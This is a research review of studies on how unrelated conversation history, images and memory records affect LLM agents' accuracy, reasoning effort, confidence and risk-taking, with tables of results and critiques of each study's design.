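In both of these studies the agent stayed on one task. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) is, its authors believe, the first formal study of conversations that switch tasks. They tested four models on 15 task switches, drawn from five datasets: news summaries, questions about tweets, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and multiple-choice questions on algebra and on human ageing. In the main comparison, six examples of one task came before a single item from another. All the earlier answers were correct, so the study varied the presence and content of the history but not whether earlier answers were right.

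Ideally an unrelated history would leave the model's answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues measured the departure from this ideal with

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ]

Here u is the new request, h is the history, and r\* is the model's most likely answer without any history. τ is zero if the history has no effect on the probability of that answer, and positive if the history makes it less likely. Llama 2 7B had a τ of 9.9 when algebra followed film reviews. With natural logarithms, this means that its original answer became about 20,000 times less likely. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a drop this large because they multiply over a long answer.

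Because the measure needs no answer key, it is practical for real conversations but doesn't show whether the new answer is worse. The table gives the change in algebra accuracy as a percentage of accuracy with no history, so a fall from 40% to 31% would appear as −22.5%.

| Model | After news summaries | After film reviews | After questions about tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −10.4% | +1.8% | −14.1% |
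| GPT-4 | −7.6% | −9.2% | −7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.3% | −13.1% | −12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | −22.6% | +12.2% | −8.5% |

The losses are large, but some are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's two losses have margins of error of 11 to 12 points. Switching to film reviews affected accuracy much less. Only one such switch changed it by more than 3%, a loss of 5.3% when Llama switched from algebra.

Newer models still lose accuracy after unrelated material, although usually less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Each question came either alone or second in a conversation, after an independent problem with the same instructions. Every model was less accurate on both tests when the question came second. The largest relative losses were about 10%, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from 74.5% to 67.0% in mathematics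 and Kimi K2 Thinking from 81.6% to 73.2% in science. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost less than a point on either test. Unlike the 2024 study, this one changed the problem but kept the same kind of task.

*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) reports larger losses than the earlier work it follows. It tested how well four models that accept images switched among six tasks. After five examples of a text task, the models did 19% to 43% worse on image tasks, depending on the model. After five examples of an image task, they did only 1% to 8% worse on text tasks.

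These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the baseline was a history of the same task rather than no history. Suppose a model scores 60 with no history, 80 after examples of the right task and 60 after examples of the wrong one. This method would give a loss of 25%, although the unrelated examples did no harm compared with no history. Kawarada and colleagues chose this baseline so that both conditions would include a history, which is reasonable for studying task switches but not for testing whether an agent should have started a new conversation.

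### Less checking and more confidence

Rodionov and colleagues also examined why accuracy fell. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, the models' reasoning was shorter when a question came in the second turn of a conversation than when it was asked alone. Gemini's reasoning about science questions shrank by 74%.

The responses were shorter mainly because the model did less checking. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 5.5% sooner after an unrelated conversation, but it wrote 21% less after that point. In another version, the researchers put a long passage of Shakespeare before the problem. The model mentioned the passage in its reasoning only to dismiss it, but the checking still shrank by 36%.

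In a follow-up, the researchers took the same nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue it in different contexts. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the context contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first.

They also had the model rate its confidence in partial solutions it had written without any unrelated text. It gave the top rating to 62% of them when the problem stood alone, 78% after an unrelated conversation and 90% after the long passage. The solutions were identical, so the unrelated text alone raised the model's confidence.

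An agent's effort and confidence can therefore depend on material that has nothing to do with its task. The direction of the effect may be surprising, since we might expect a long and messy morning to make an agent more hesitant. But this experiment varied only whether unrelated text was present, so it can't show whether a failed repair would affect an agent differently from a successful one.

### Irrelevant images and a risky choice

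Zheng (2026) measured choices as well as beliefs in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, played an investment game in blocks of six rounds. In each round, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The stock stayed good or bad throughout a block, so the model could learn which it was from the results.

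If p is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of a gain is 0.25 + 0.5p and the expected payoff in dollars is

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

This exceeds the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8. Starting from even odds, one gain raises p only to 0.75, but a second raises it to 0.9. To earn the most, a model should therefore wait until it has seen at least two more gains than losses.

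Before each choice, the model saw an image and described the past events it brought to mind. The images ranged from a successful marriage proposal to a defeated sports team, and the instructions stated that they had nothing to do with the investment. Moving from negative to positive images still raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated probabilities that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

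The models appeared to estimate the stock's quality accurately whichever image they had seen, but they acted differently on the same estimate. A test that measured only their probability estimates would have missed this difference. An agent might likewise put its chance of completing a job at 70% whether an earlier repair had failed or succeeded, but turn down the job more often after the failure.

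In the main experiment, the models stated their probability at the end of the round, after seeing the stock's latest result. When Zheng instead asked for it right after the image, the probabilities shifted along with the choices. The gap between belief and choice may therefore be partly due to the delay, and asking about beliefs at the moment of decision is more likely to detect an effect.

The image seems to affect the model's choice through what the model writes about it. Once Zheng accounted for how positive that text was, the image itself no longer had a statistically significant effect. The GPT-5.4 models were less affected than the older ones. In a separate experiment, the tone of unrelated training text also affected how much risk a model took. GPT-4o mini chose the stock 51% of the time after training on positive invented restaurant reviews and 42% after training on negative ones.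 That training changed the model's weights, so this effect is not carryover within a context.

### Early profits in the newsvendor problem

An earlier phase of a game can also affect a later one. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand and cannot keep what is left over. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three older models play it over many rounds. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost 3 in the high-profit phase and 9 in the low-profit phase. Some runs began with the high-profit phase and others with the low-profit phase. When demand was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300, the best order was 225 units in the high-profit phase and 75 in the low-profit phase, whichever came first.

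Liu and colleagues conclude that the first phase sets habits that persist into the second. They point out that GPT-4 adjusted its order towards the latest demand in 77.5% of early rounds in the high-profit phase and in 80.0% of early rounds after profits fell. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 might do so equally often at any profit level, even without an earlier phase.

Comparing the same phase in the two positions is more informative. Judging by the published scores for how far orders moved from average demand, GPT-4o ordered about 158 units in the low-profit phase when that phase came first, and about 179 when it followed the high-profit phase. GPT-4 also ordered more when the low-profit phase came second, but only by about 7 units, and a small Llama model ordered about 3 units fewer. GPT-4o's orders look like assimilation to the earlier phase, but there were only ten runs per condition,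 and a phase that comes second also has a longer history before it. The study also varied the profit margin, which changed how much the models earned, so it did not isolate the effect of success or failure.

### Three explanations

The explanations for these effects fall into three groups, which lead to different predictions. The first is copying, in which a model continues the patterns in its context, whether good or bad. The second is inference about the author. A model learns to predict text by inferring what sort of person or process produced it, so a history full of mistakes may lead it to write as a careless agent would. The third is dilution, in which a longer context leaves less attention for the instructions and the new task.

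| Change to the history | Copying | Inference about the author | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors replace correct answers, same length | More errors | More errors | No change |
| More neutral text, no errors | Little change | Little change | Worse answers |
| Errors come before a task of a very different form | Little change | More errors | Same as after correct answers |

Accuracy fell when errors replaced correct answers in a context of the same length, so dilution alone doesn't explain self-conditioning. Copying and inference are both consistent with this result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model produces the most likely continuation of its context, and compare this to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". That phrase describes inference well, but their experiment didn't test inference against copying, because the task never changed form.

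Copying can be quite literal. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number each record in a list as it processed them. When Serval raised one of the model's numbers by ten, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later record, the model returned to the right count within two records. The model made no new mistakes, because it correctly added one each time, whereas in self-conditioning the additions themselves get worse. Gumaan found that small models repeated a call mainly because it was in the context, whatever message followed it, which is also easiest to explain as copying.

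The losses after a task switch probably also involve copying. All the earlier answers were correct, so the models were not imitating a careless author, and Gupta and colleagues found no relation between the length of earlier answers and the size of the loss. If models copy the form of earlier answers, changing the answer format should increase the loss. Kawarada and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini lost about 6 points more when the format changed after three or five examples, but the other models did not show this effect consistently.

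Dilution is the explanation that best fits the shortened reasoning, which shrank further as the researchers added more unrelated text. But a long history doesn't inevitably shorten reasoning this much. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples that included irrelevant material. Its reasoning after a long unrelated conversation was then almost as long as normal, which suggests that the original model was partly reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input. The trained model's accuracy after such a conversation was still 1.6 points lower than with no history.

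Serval's other results are also evidence against a simple effect of length. Without extra text, Qwen3-8B numbered all 8,000 records correctly. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the prompt was only about 14% longer by the hundredth record. A shorter block, which listed codes the model had already seen, made the numbering fail even sooner. The blocks may have caused the errors by interrupting a pattern that the model had been copying. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another possibility, called attentional residue, in which irrelevant text continues to bias attention in later parts of the prompt. That bias could depend on the text's subject as well as its length.

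The effect of Zheng's images is harder to explain. Dilution can't explain why cheerful images had a different effect from sad ones, and copying can't either, because the images contained no earlier investment choices. Inference could, if a model that has just written down happy memories goes on to choose as an optimistic person would. Zheng's explanation is that the image leads the model to recall related material, which then influences how it acts on its estimate.

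For the grant review, dilution predicts the same result after a failed repair as after a successful one of equal length. Copying predicts little difference unless the repair log contains something the agent can reuse in the review, such as a rating or a stock phrase. Only inference gives a clear reason for the failure itself to matter. It predicts a less competent review but not necessarily a lower score, since a careless reviewer could just as easily miss a flaw and score the proposal too high.

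### The missing experiment

Brief searches of arXiv found no experiment that measured an agent's confidence, effort or risk-taking on one task after it had succeeded or failed at an unrelated one. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the closest ones found each lack part of this design.

Nakayashiki isolated the effect of a reported outcome, but on a repeated job. Sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when the log reported a failure and 0.2% of the time when it reported a success. Both groups read the same lesson, drawn from a failure, so the reported outcome made the difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, success and failure changed models' confidence and willingness to take on work, but the earlier contracts were relevant to the later ones.

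In *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), agents based on GPT-4o mini took part in a simulated economy or social network, then took a separate, standard test of cognitive biases with their memories intact. Compared with agents that had no memories, those from the economy were less averse to losses and more attached to things they owned. Those from the social network put more weight on immediate rewards and favoured their own group more. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that regular gains and losses had made the agents from the economy less sensitive to losing. But they did not compare agents that had prospered with agents that had lost money, so the cause could equally be the talk of prices and wages rather than the outcomes.

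Research on people suggests that the direction of any such effect may depend on whether the earlier loss is final. As *Representation Without Control* (2026) recounts, people tend to take more risk after a loss they could still win back, and less once they have paid it. If agents behaved the same way, a database that is still down might make an agent bolder in its next task, while one the user has given up on might make it more cautious.

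## How agents reuse records of past tasks

Earlier errors and unrelated images can affect a model only once they are in its context. A record in a memory store is outside the context until the system retrieves it, and many systems select records by how closely they resemble the new task.

Suppose the agent saves the morning's repair as a record with three parts: the task ("restore the customer database from last night's backup"), the steps it took, and the outcome ("failed"). In the afternoon, it reaches the data management page of the sediment proposal. The applicants plan to keep their measurements in a database and restore it from a nightly backup if anything goes wrong. The agent searches its saved records for ones that resemble this page.

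A common way to compare the embeddings of two texts, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds up the results. Dividing by the magnitudes of the two lists keeps the answer between −1 and 1, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. If the repair record scores 0.62 and nothing else in the store scores above 0.35, the software will retrieve the repair record. This happens because both texts are about databases and backups, even though one is a request for a repair and the other is a request for an opinion on a research plan.

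If the software compares only task descriptions, a failed repair would score the same as a successful one with the same description. The outcome label, here "failed", can still affect whether the record is stored, how a model turns it into a lesson, and how the agent interprets it after retrieval.

### Similar tasks, similar outputs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output often resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. Much of a memory store's usefulness comes from this behavior, since an agent that imitates a good solution to a similar task will often succeed.

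In a 2025 preprint of this work, Xiong and colleagues describe how they measured both kinds of similarity in three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and the third identified attacks in network traffic.

| Agent | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Cosine similarity of the questions | Score from a program that detects copied code |
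| Driving | Closeness of the car's state, goal and recent path | Closeness of the planned paths |
| Network traffic | Average relative difference between measurements of the traffic | Similarity of the answers' embeddings |

For two paths v₁ and v₂, the output similarity is

exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

where ‖v₁ − v₂‖ is the distance between them. Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 1 score about 0.37, and paths at a distance of 2 score about 0.02. The preprint's appendix describes the second path as the correct one rather than the one in the record. That would measure accuracy instead of imitation, but it is probably a slip, since the main text describes a comparison with the record.

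Changing an agent's records gives better evidence of imitation than finding similar outputs, because similar questions often have similar right answers. Even an agent with no memory would write similar code for two questions about drug doses. Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved situations but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones, and it did better from the start. When they instead added random errors to its initial records, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. These tests changed only the quality of the stored answers, so the agent must have been using them.

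### How errors spread through a store

An agent that imitates its records also copies the mistakes in them. If it stores the flawed result, it may retrieve two bad records instead of one the next time it faces a similar task. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To study it, they started each agent with the same small set of records and changed only the rule for adding new ones.

The 2026 version includes a fourth agent, which predicts numbers from examples. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of reading-group slides about that version, lists these success rates:

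| Agent | Adds nothing | Adds every record | Adds records that pass a rough check | Adds only correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | 67.5% | 55.5% | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Hospital records | 16.8% | 13.1% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Driving | 40.1% | 32.3% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| Network traffic | 71.5% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 85.4% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for all four agents. For example, when the driving agent saved everything, or everything that passed the rough check, it fell further and further behind a copy whose retrieved records all contained correct paths. When it saved only good paths, it gradually caught up with that copy and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. Ida suggests this was because the "correct" paths came from human drivers and were not always the best ones.

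The strict rule compares each output with a known answer, which a deployed agent usually can't do. For the three realistic agents, GPT-4o mini did the rough check. A judge trained on 300 examples did better, bringing the hospital agent to 34.7%.

These verdicts determined what the agent stored, but each record contained only the task and the output, so the later agent never saw the verdict. A wrong verdict caused harm by letting a bad answer into the store.

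Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records. One rule removed those that the agent rarely retrieved. Another looked at how well later tasks had gone when the agent used the record, and deleted it if

(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₙ) / n ≤ β

Here n is the number of tasks that used the record, Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and β is a threshold. The rule applied only after the agent had retrieved the record about five times. For the hospital agent, β was 0.7, so the rule would delete a record used in six tasks, four of which succeeded (0.67).

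According to Ida's slides, when only correct records were added, the second rule raised accuracy from 38.7% to 42.1% on hospital questions and from 85.4% to 89.6% on network traffic. It made little difference to driving and made number prediction slightly worse. In the preprint, using both rules shrank the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and improved its accuracy. But when the verdicts came from the rough check, deleting by results lowered accuracy on network traffic from 60.7% to 53.1%.

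Many of the records this rule deleted had matched their new tasks about as well as the ones it kept, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. The failed repair might be such a record, since a restore script is no use in a grant review and the agent may ignore it.

Deleting records based on the results of later tasks can cause problems when those tasks are unrelated to the records. An agent could delete a sound record of a database repair because it kept retrieving that record for difficult grant reviews that went badly. The outcome of the reviews would then affect the next database repair, which the agent would do without the record.

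### Ratings that favour the wrong thing

A rating can also favour some quality that has little to do with success. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested this with a rating that rewarded long answers:

biased score = fair score + α × b

Here b is how far an answer's length is above the average, in standard deviations, and α sets the strength of the bias. An older DeepSeek model wrote four answers to each open-ended question. The software saved the answer with the highest biased score in one memory store and the answer with the highest fair score in another. A second agent then answered new questions using memories from one of the two stores.

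Liu's measure, Γ, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores that the second agent's answers received. This is the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. For example, the distance between scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 2, 3 and 4 is 1.

Γ was 13.2 (95% interval 9.1 to 21.1) when every memory came from the biased store and no model had rewritten it. It fell to 2.0 when a model merged and summarised the memories first, probably because summaries are short. The value of 13.2 is surprisingly large, because the stored answers had similar average lengths: 298 words with the biased rating and 290 with the fair one.

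In a separate test of mixed stores, Γ was 1.2 when 20% of the memories were biased and rose steadily to 9.7 when all of them were. Liu concludes there is no observed safe threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because Γ is a distance, so it can't be negative and chance alone will usually make it positive. Liu gives no margin of error for the 1.2, and other parts of the study put Γ for a fully biased store at 6.8 and 13.2, so the 1.2 may be noise.

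When the rating rewarded phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show", the bias did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs (Γ = 0.00). An earlier run had given a Γ of 11.5, which Liu could not replicate. The published figures for mixed stores with this bias come from that earlier run.

Newer models also showed no measurable length bias. Γ was 0.00 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run. Newer models may be less influenced by the length of their examples. But answers written with different memories would normally differ by at least a few words, so an exact zero is odd, and the measure may have missed small effects.

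The biased ratings changed which answers entered the store, so the second agent read different answers. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if two agents read the same answer with different ratings.

### Records rewritten as lessons

Careful selection keeps bad records out of a store, but a model can still introduce faults when it rewrites good ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. In these puzzles, from a family called ARC-AGI, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. The researchers gave the model correct solutions to the same puzzles and had it update a set of lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only a little over half of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the results this is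 roughly the success rate.)

The researchers chose puzzles that the model had just solved, perhaps with some luck, so some drop was to be expected. But the model still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass. In ten repeats with a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten. Context length did not cause the drop either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

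To find out which part of the process caused the harm, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons.

| How the model updated its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
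| Wrote no lessons and kept the original solutions | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but its figures don't clearly support this. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons from the model raised it by another 20. A model that reads its old lessons before writing new ones seems to carry old mistakes into the new lessons, much as it repeats its own errors in a long conversation.

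When the model had to write lessons after every batch, it often merged records from different types of puzzle. In simulated household chores, lessons from one kind of task lost the conditions under which they applied, which is the over-generalization that Du warns about. An agent that had learned to pick up an object and put it somewhere then did worse on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In an online shop, removing one stored procedure raised the success rate, because that procedure had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now".

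Newer models had similar trouble when they managed their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Still, DeepSeek finished ten points below its score without memory, while Claude finished eight points above its own.

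Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent follows a bad rule, the software records what the agent did, and a model later derives the same rule from that record.

Wang and colleagues have only thin evidence for the cycle itself. They flagged a rule as suspect if agents succeeded less often in tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings examined, rules derived from work that had used a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But this test would also flag good rules for hard tasks, and the rules derived from those tasks. Wang and colleagues present the result as an association, not as proof that errors reproduce.

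Wang and colleagues have evidence that storing lessons does harm. Their memory design, called "Anti-Persistence" in the paper's subtitle, keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes. It writes guidance for a new task when past results suggest that this will help, then discards the guidance afterwards. They compared this design with a version that stored the guidance for reuse.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
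|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Stored guidance hurt the weaker model far more. Discarding guidance does not fully break the cycle, because the actions the agent took under bad guidance stay in its records.

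In a small, direct test of the rules' content, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, for the same kinds of task. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks that involved operating simulated apps. It succeeded in 23% of them with no rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The correct rules helped, but the incorrect ones lowered the total by only about one task, a difference that could easily be chance.

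### Memories from other coding domains

These agents all drew mostly on records of the same kind of work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested records from other kinds of work. They used six sets of programming tasks, including short competition problems, repairs to large code projects, machine-learning research and replicating scientific results. For each set, the store contained only memories from the other five. The software retrieved the three closest memories and added them to the agent's instructions.

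The memories came in four forms, from the full series of commands and results to a short "insight" that left out file names and other details. Insights worked best, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts by an average of 3.7 percentage points, from 52.3% to 56.0%. Judging by the published rates, that is 18 more tasks out of 491. The gain on a single attempt was 1.9 points. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points over three attempts.

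Full records raised success by only about one point overall and lowered it on two of the six sets. Success fell from 31.5% to 27.0% on command-line tasks and from 66.7% to 58.3% on machine-learning research, though the second drop appears to be a single task out of 12.

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memories but failed with them. They describe three kinds of failure. In the first, the agent anchored on a misleading memory that resembled the task only on the surface. In the second, advice about testing gave the agent false confidence, so it relied on superficial checks and missed requirements. In the third, the agent applied a good practice where it didn't fit.

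In one case, an agent had to complete a small C++ program that converts a person's age into years on other planets. It retrieved a memory of writing a single file in another language, R, and copied the method. It overwrote the project's existing files without checking their structure, and failed. In another case, an agent had to improve a maze-solving program and train five versions of it. It retrieved sensible advice to check that the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment, but took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training.

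The gain suggests that memories from other domains help more often than they hurt, at least in programming. The 18 extra tasks are what remains after subtracting failures like these. An overwritten file also counts as one failed task in a benchmark, but the damage could be much worse in a real project.

The benefits came mostly from general habits, such as making small changes and testing them. When GPT-5 sorted the successes by what the memory had contributed, only 5.5% involved a specific algorithm or problem-solving strategy. A fixed instruction to test one's work might therefore provide much of the same benefit without the risk of retrieving an R script for a C++ project. Even the general habits may be of little use in reviewing a grant proposal, which doesn't involve writing and running code as all six sets of tasks did.

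Kim and colleagues found short lessons better than full records, while Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The details of a past task are useful when the next one is similar, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately removed the most similar records. Each of their lessons also came from a single run, and no model rewrote the lessons afterwards.

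### What the outcome label changed

None of these studies changed only a record's outcome label. Xiong et al. and Liu used verdicts to decide what to store, so the later agents read different content. In the puzzle experiment, every record was a correct solution, and only the way the model rewrote it varied. Wang et al. varied whether guidance stayed in the store and, in the small test, whether the rules were correct. Kim et al. varied whether the agent had memories and what form they took.

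In the programming study, a model first labeled each run a success or a failure, and this label determined the instructions for writing the memory. For one form of memory, the instructions were to record the strategy behind a success so that agents could reuse it, or the mistaken strategy behind a failure so that they could avoid it. The same repair script could therefore be recorded as a procedure to copy or a mistake to avoid, depending on the label. If the agent then retrieved this memory while reading the sediment proposal, it might judge a nightly backup to be a sound plan if the script had been labeled a success, or a careless one if it had been labeled a failure.

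## How unrelated memories change later advice and actions

An agent's memory store usually holds many records unrelated to the current task, such as the user's hobbies, another client's case or a habit that someone mentioned once. These records can change the agent's advice and actions even when nobody has tampered with the store.

Most experiments on this problem vary the content of the memories, or whether the agent has any. None of those described here varies only the outcome of an earlier task, so although they show how easily an irrelevant record can affect later work, they don't show whether a record of failure affects it differently from a record of success.

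### Memories retrieved for unrelated questions

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on an existing collection of long conversations. Of these, 318 are unrelated to the user's known interests. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages. A language model scored each answer, where 100 meant no unnecessary personal references.

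The table gives the average scores on these unrelated questions. The last column shows how well GPT-4o mini did on a separate recall test with the same memory systems.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini, unrelated questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unrelated questions | GPT-4o mini, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | – |
| Plain similarity search | 77.6 | 69.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 32.5 | 6.1 |
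| MemU | 38.0 | 25.7 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 30.5 | 77.9 |

The scores show that the agents often used memories they should have ignored, though a low score doesn't mean the answer was wrong. The near-perfect scores without memory are almost automatic, because an agent that knows nothing about the user can hardly mention the user's hobbies.

Retrieval causes part of the problem. The memory systems returned records even for completely unrelated questions, although most of those records had a low similarity to the question. Stricter matching would not solve the whole problem, because MemU's records had an average similarity of about 80% for another 100 questions that only appeared to concern the user's interests. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

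Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to cause more unwanted personalisation. However, Mem0 did far worse than plain similarity search on both recall and unrelated questions, so unwanted personal references are not simply a side effect of good memory. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark based on real social-media activity, that adding a memory module could increase over-personalisation in some models and reduce it in others.

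### Advice that draws on the wrong memories

Some chatbots put the user's whole list of memories into every conversation, without a retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way. In 200 cases, the question came from one area of life, such as health, and the list included tempting but irrelevant memories from another, such as education. In another 100 cases, the model needed at least one of the memories to answer well. The lists averaged ten entries.

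A language model rated how much the irrelevant memories influenced each answer on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. The table shows five of the tested models.

| Model | Irrelevant memory influenced the answer | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
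| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o seems to have avoided irrelevant memories partly because it used few memories of any kind. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and was still among the better models at ignoring irrelevant ones, so a model does not have to give up one ability to gain the other.

The median failure rate of 53% can overstate how often a single answer misuses memories. Each model answered every question about irrelevant memories three times, and one bad answer was enough to count as a failure. A model with a 53% failure rate could therefore have misused memories in anywhere from 18% of its answers, if each failed case had only one bad answer, to 53%, if all three were bad.

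The cases were also unusually difficult. A search program generated variations and favoured those that made three test models fail. The researchers then checked the best candidates on three other models and reviewed each one by hand. When they randomly swapped the memories between cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. A random unrelated memory therefore does much less harm than one with a misleading link to the question, such as a shared phrase or theme.

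The researchers used another 200 cases to test whether stored beliefs made a model too ready to agree with the user. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and it fell substantially when they turned the memories off. But the beliefs were often about the same subject as the question, so these results are weaker evidence about unrelated memories.

Filtering the list by similarity with a strict threshold cut the average failure rate for irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

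### Private habits and professional settings

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of a user's private life change the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. Users may never see these settings, so a change in them is harder to spot than an odd remark about cooking. The benchmark has 105 tasks from seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one example, an agent has to choose how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge. A memory that the user skims novels can lead the agent to choose "quick" over "comprehensive", even though it has no bearing on the task.

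The researchers compared biased memories, which described a habit such as impatience or thrift, with neutral memories and with no memories. The neutral memories also described the user's private life, in the same format and at about the same length, but without the habit. The researchers can therefore separate the effect of the memories' content from the effect of having memories at all.

For each task, the researchers listed the critical settings and which values would be worse. They then calculated

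degradation rate = critical settings that moved to a worse value / all critical settings

tool-drift = rate with biased memories − rate with neutral memories

A setting counted as moved if it was worse than the one the agent chose without memories. If two of a task's five critical settings got worse, the rate was 40%.

| Model | Neutral memories | Biased memories | Tool-drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 83.0% | 78.0 points |
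| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 79.7% | 74.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9% | 72.3% | 64.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0% | 70.0% | 58.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1% | 66.0% | 57.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 50.0% | 43.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 40.7% | 34.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2% | 38.3% | 33.1 points |

Neutral memories made little difference. Even the 5% to 12% in that column may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

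The biased memories had a very large effect, but Dabas and colleagues stress that the benchmark represents a worst case. An automated process revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. To see how much this tailoring mattered, the researchers gave two models biased memories written for a different task, which shared no wording with the new request or its settings. Both models still drifted, but tool-drift fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

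The same two models also drifted when memory software decided what to store and retrieve. Across three such programs, tool-drift was 26 to 36 points for GPT-5.4 and 59 to 68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software often dropped the private context from a memory, so a remark about one part of the user's life became a general preference. Models can over-generalize in the same way when they rewrite records of past tasks as lessons.

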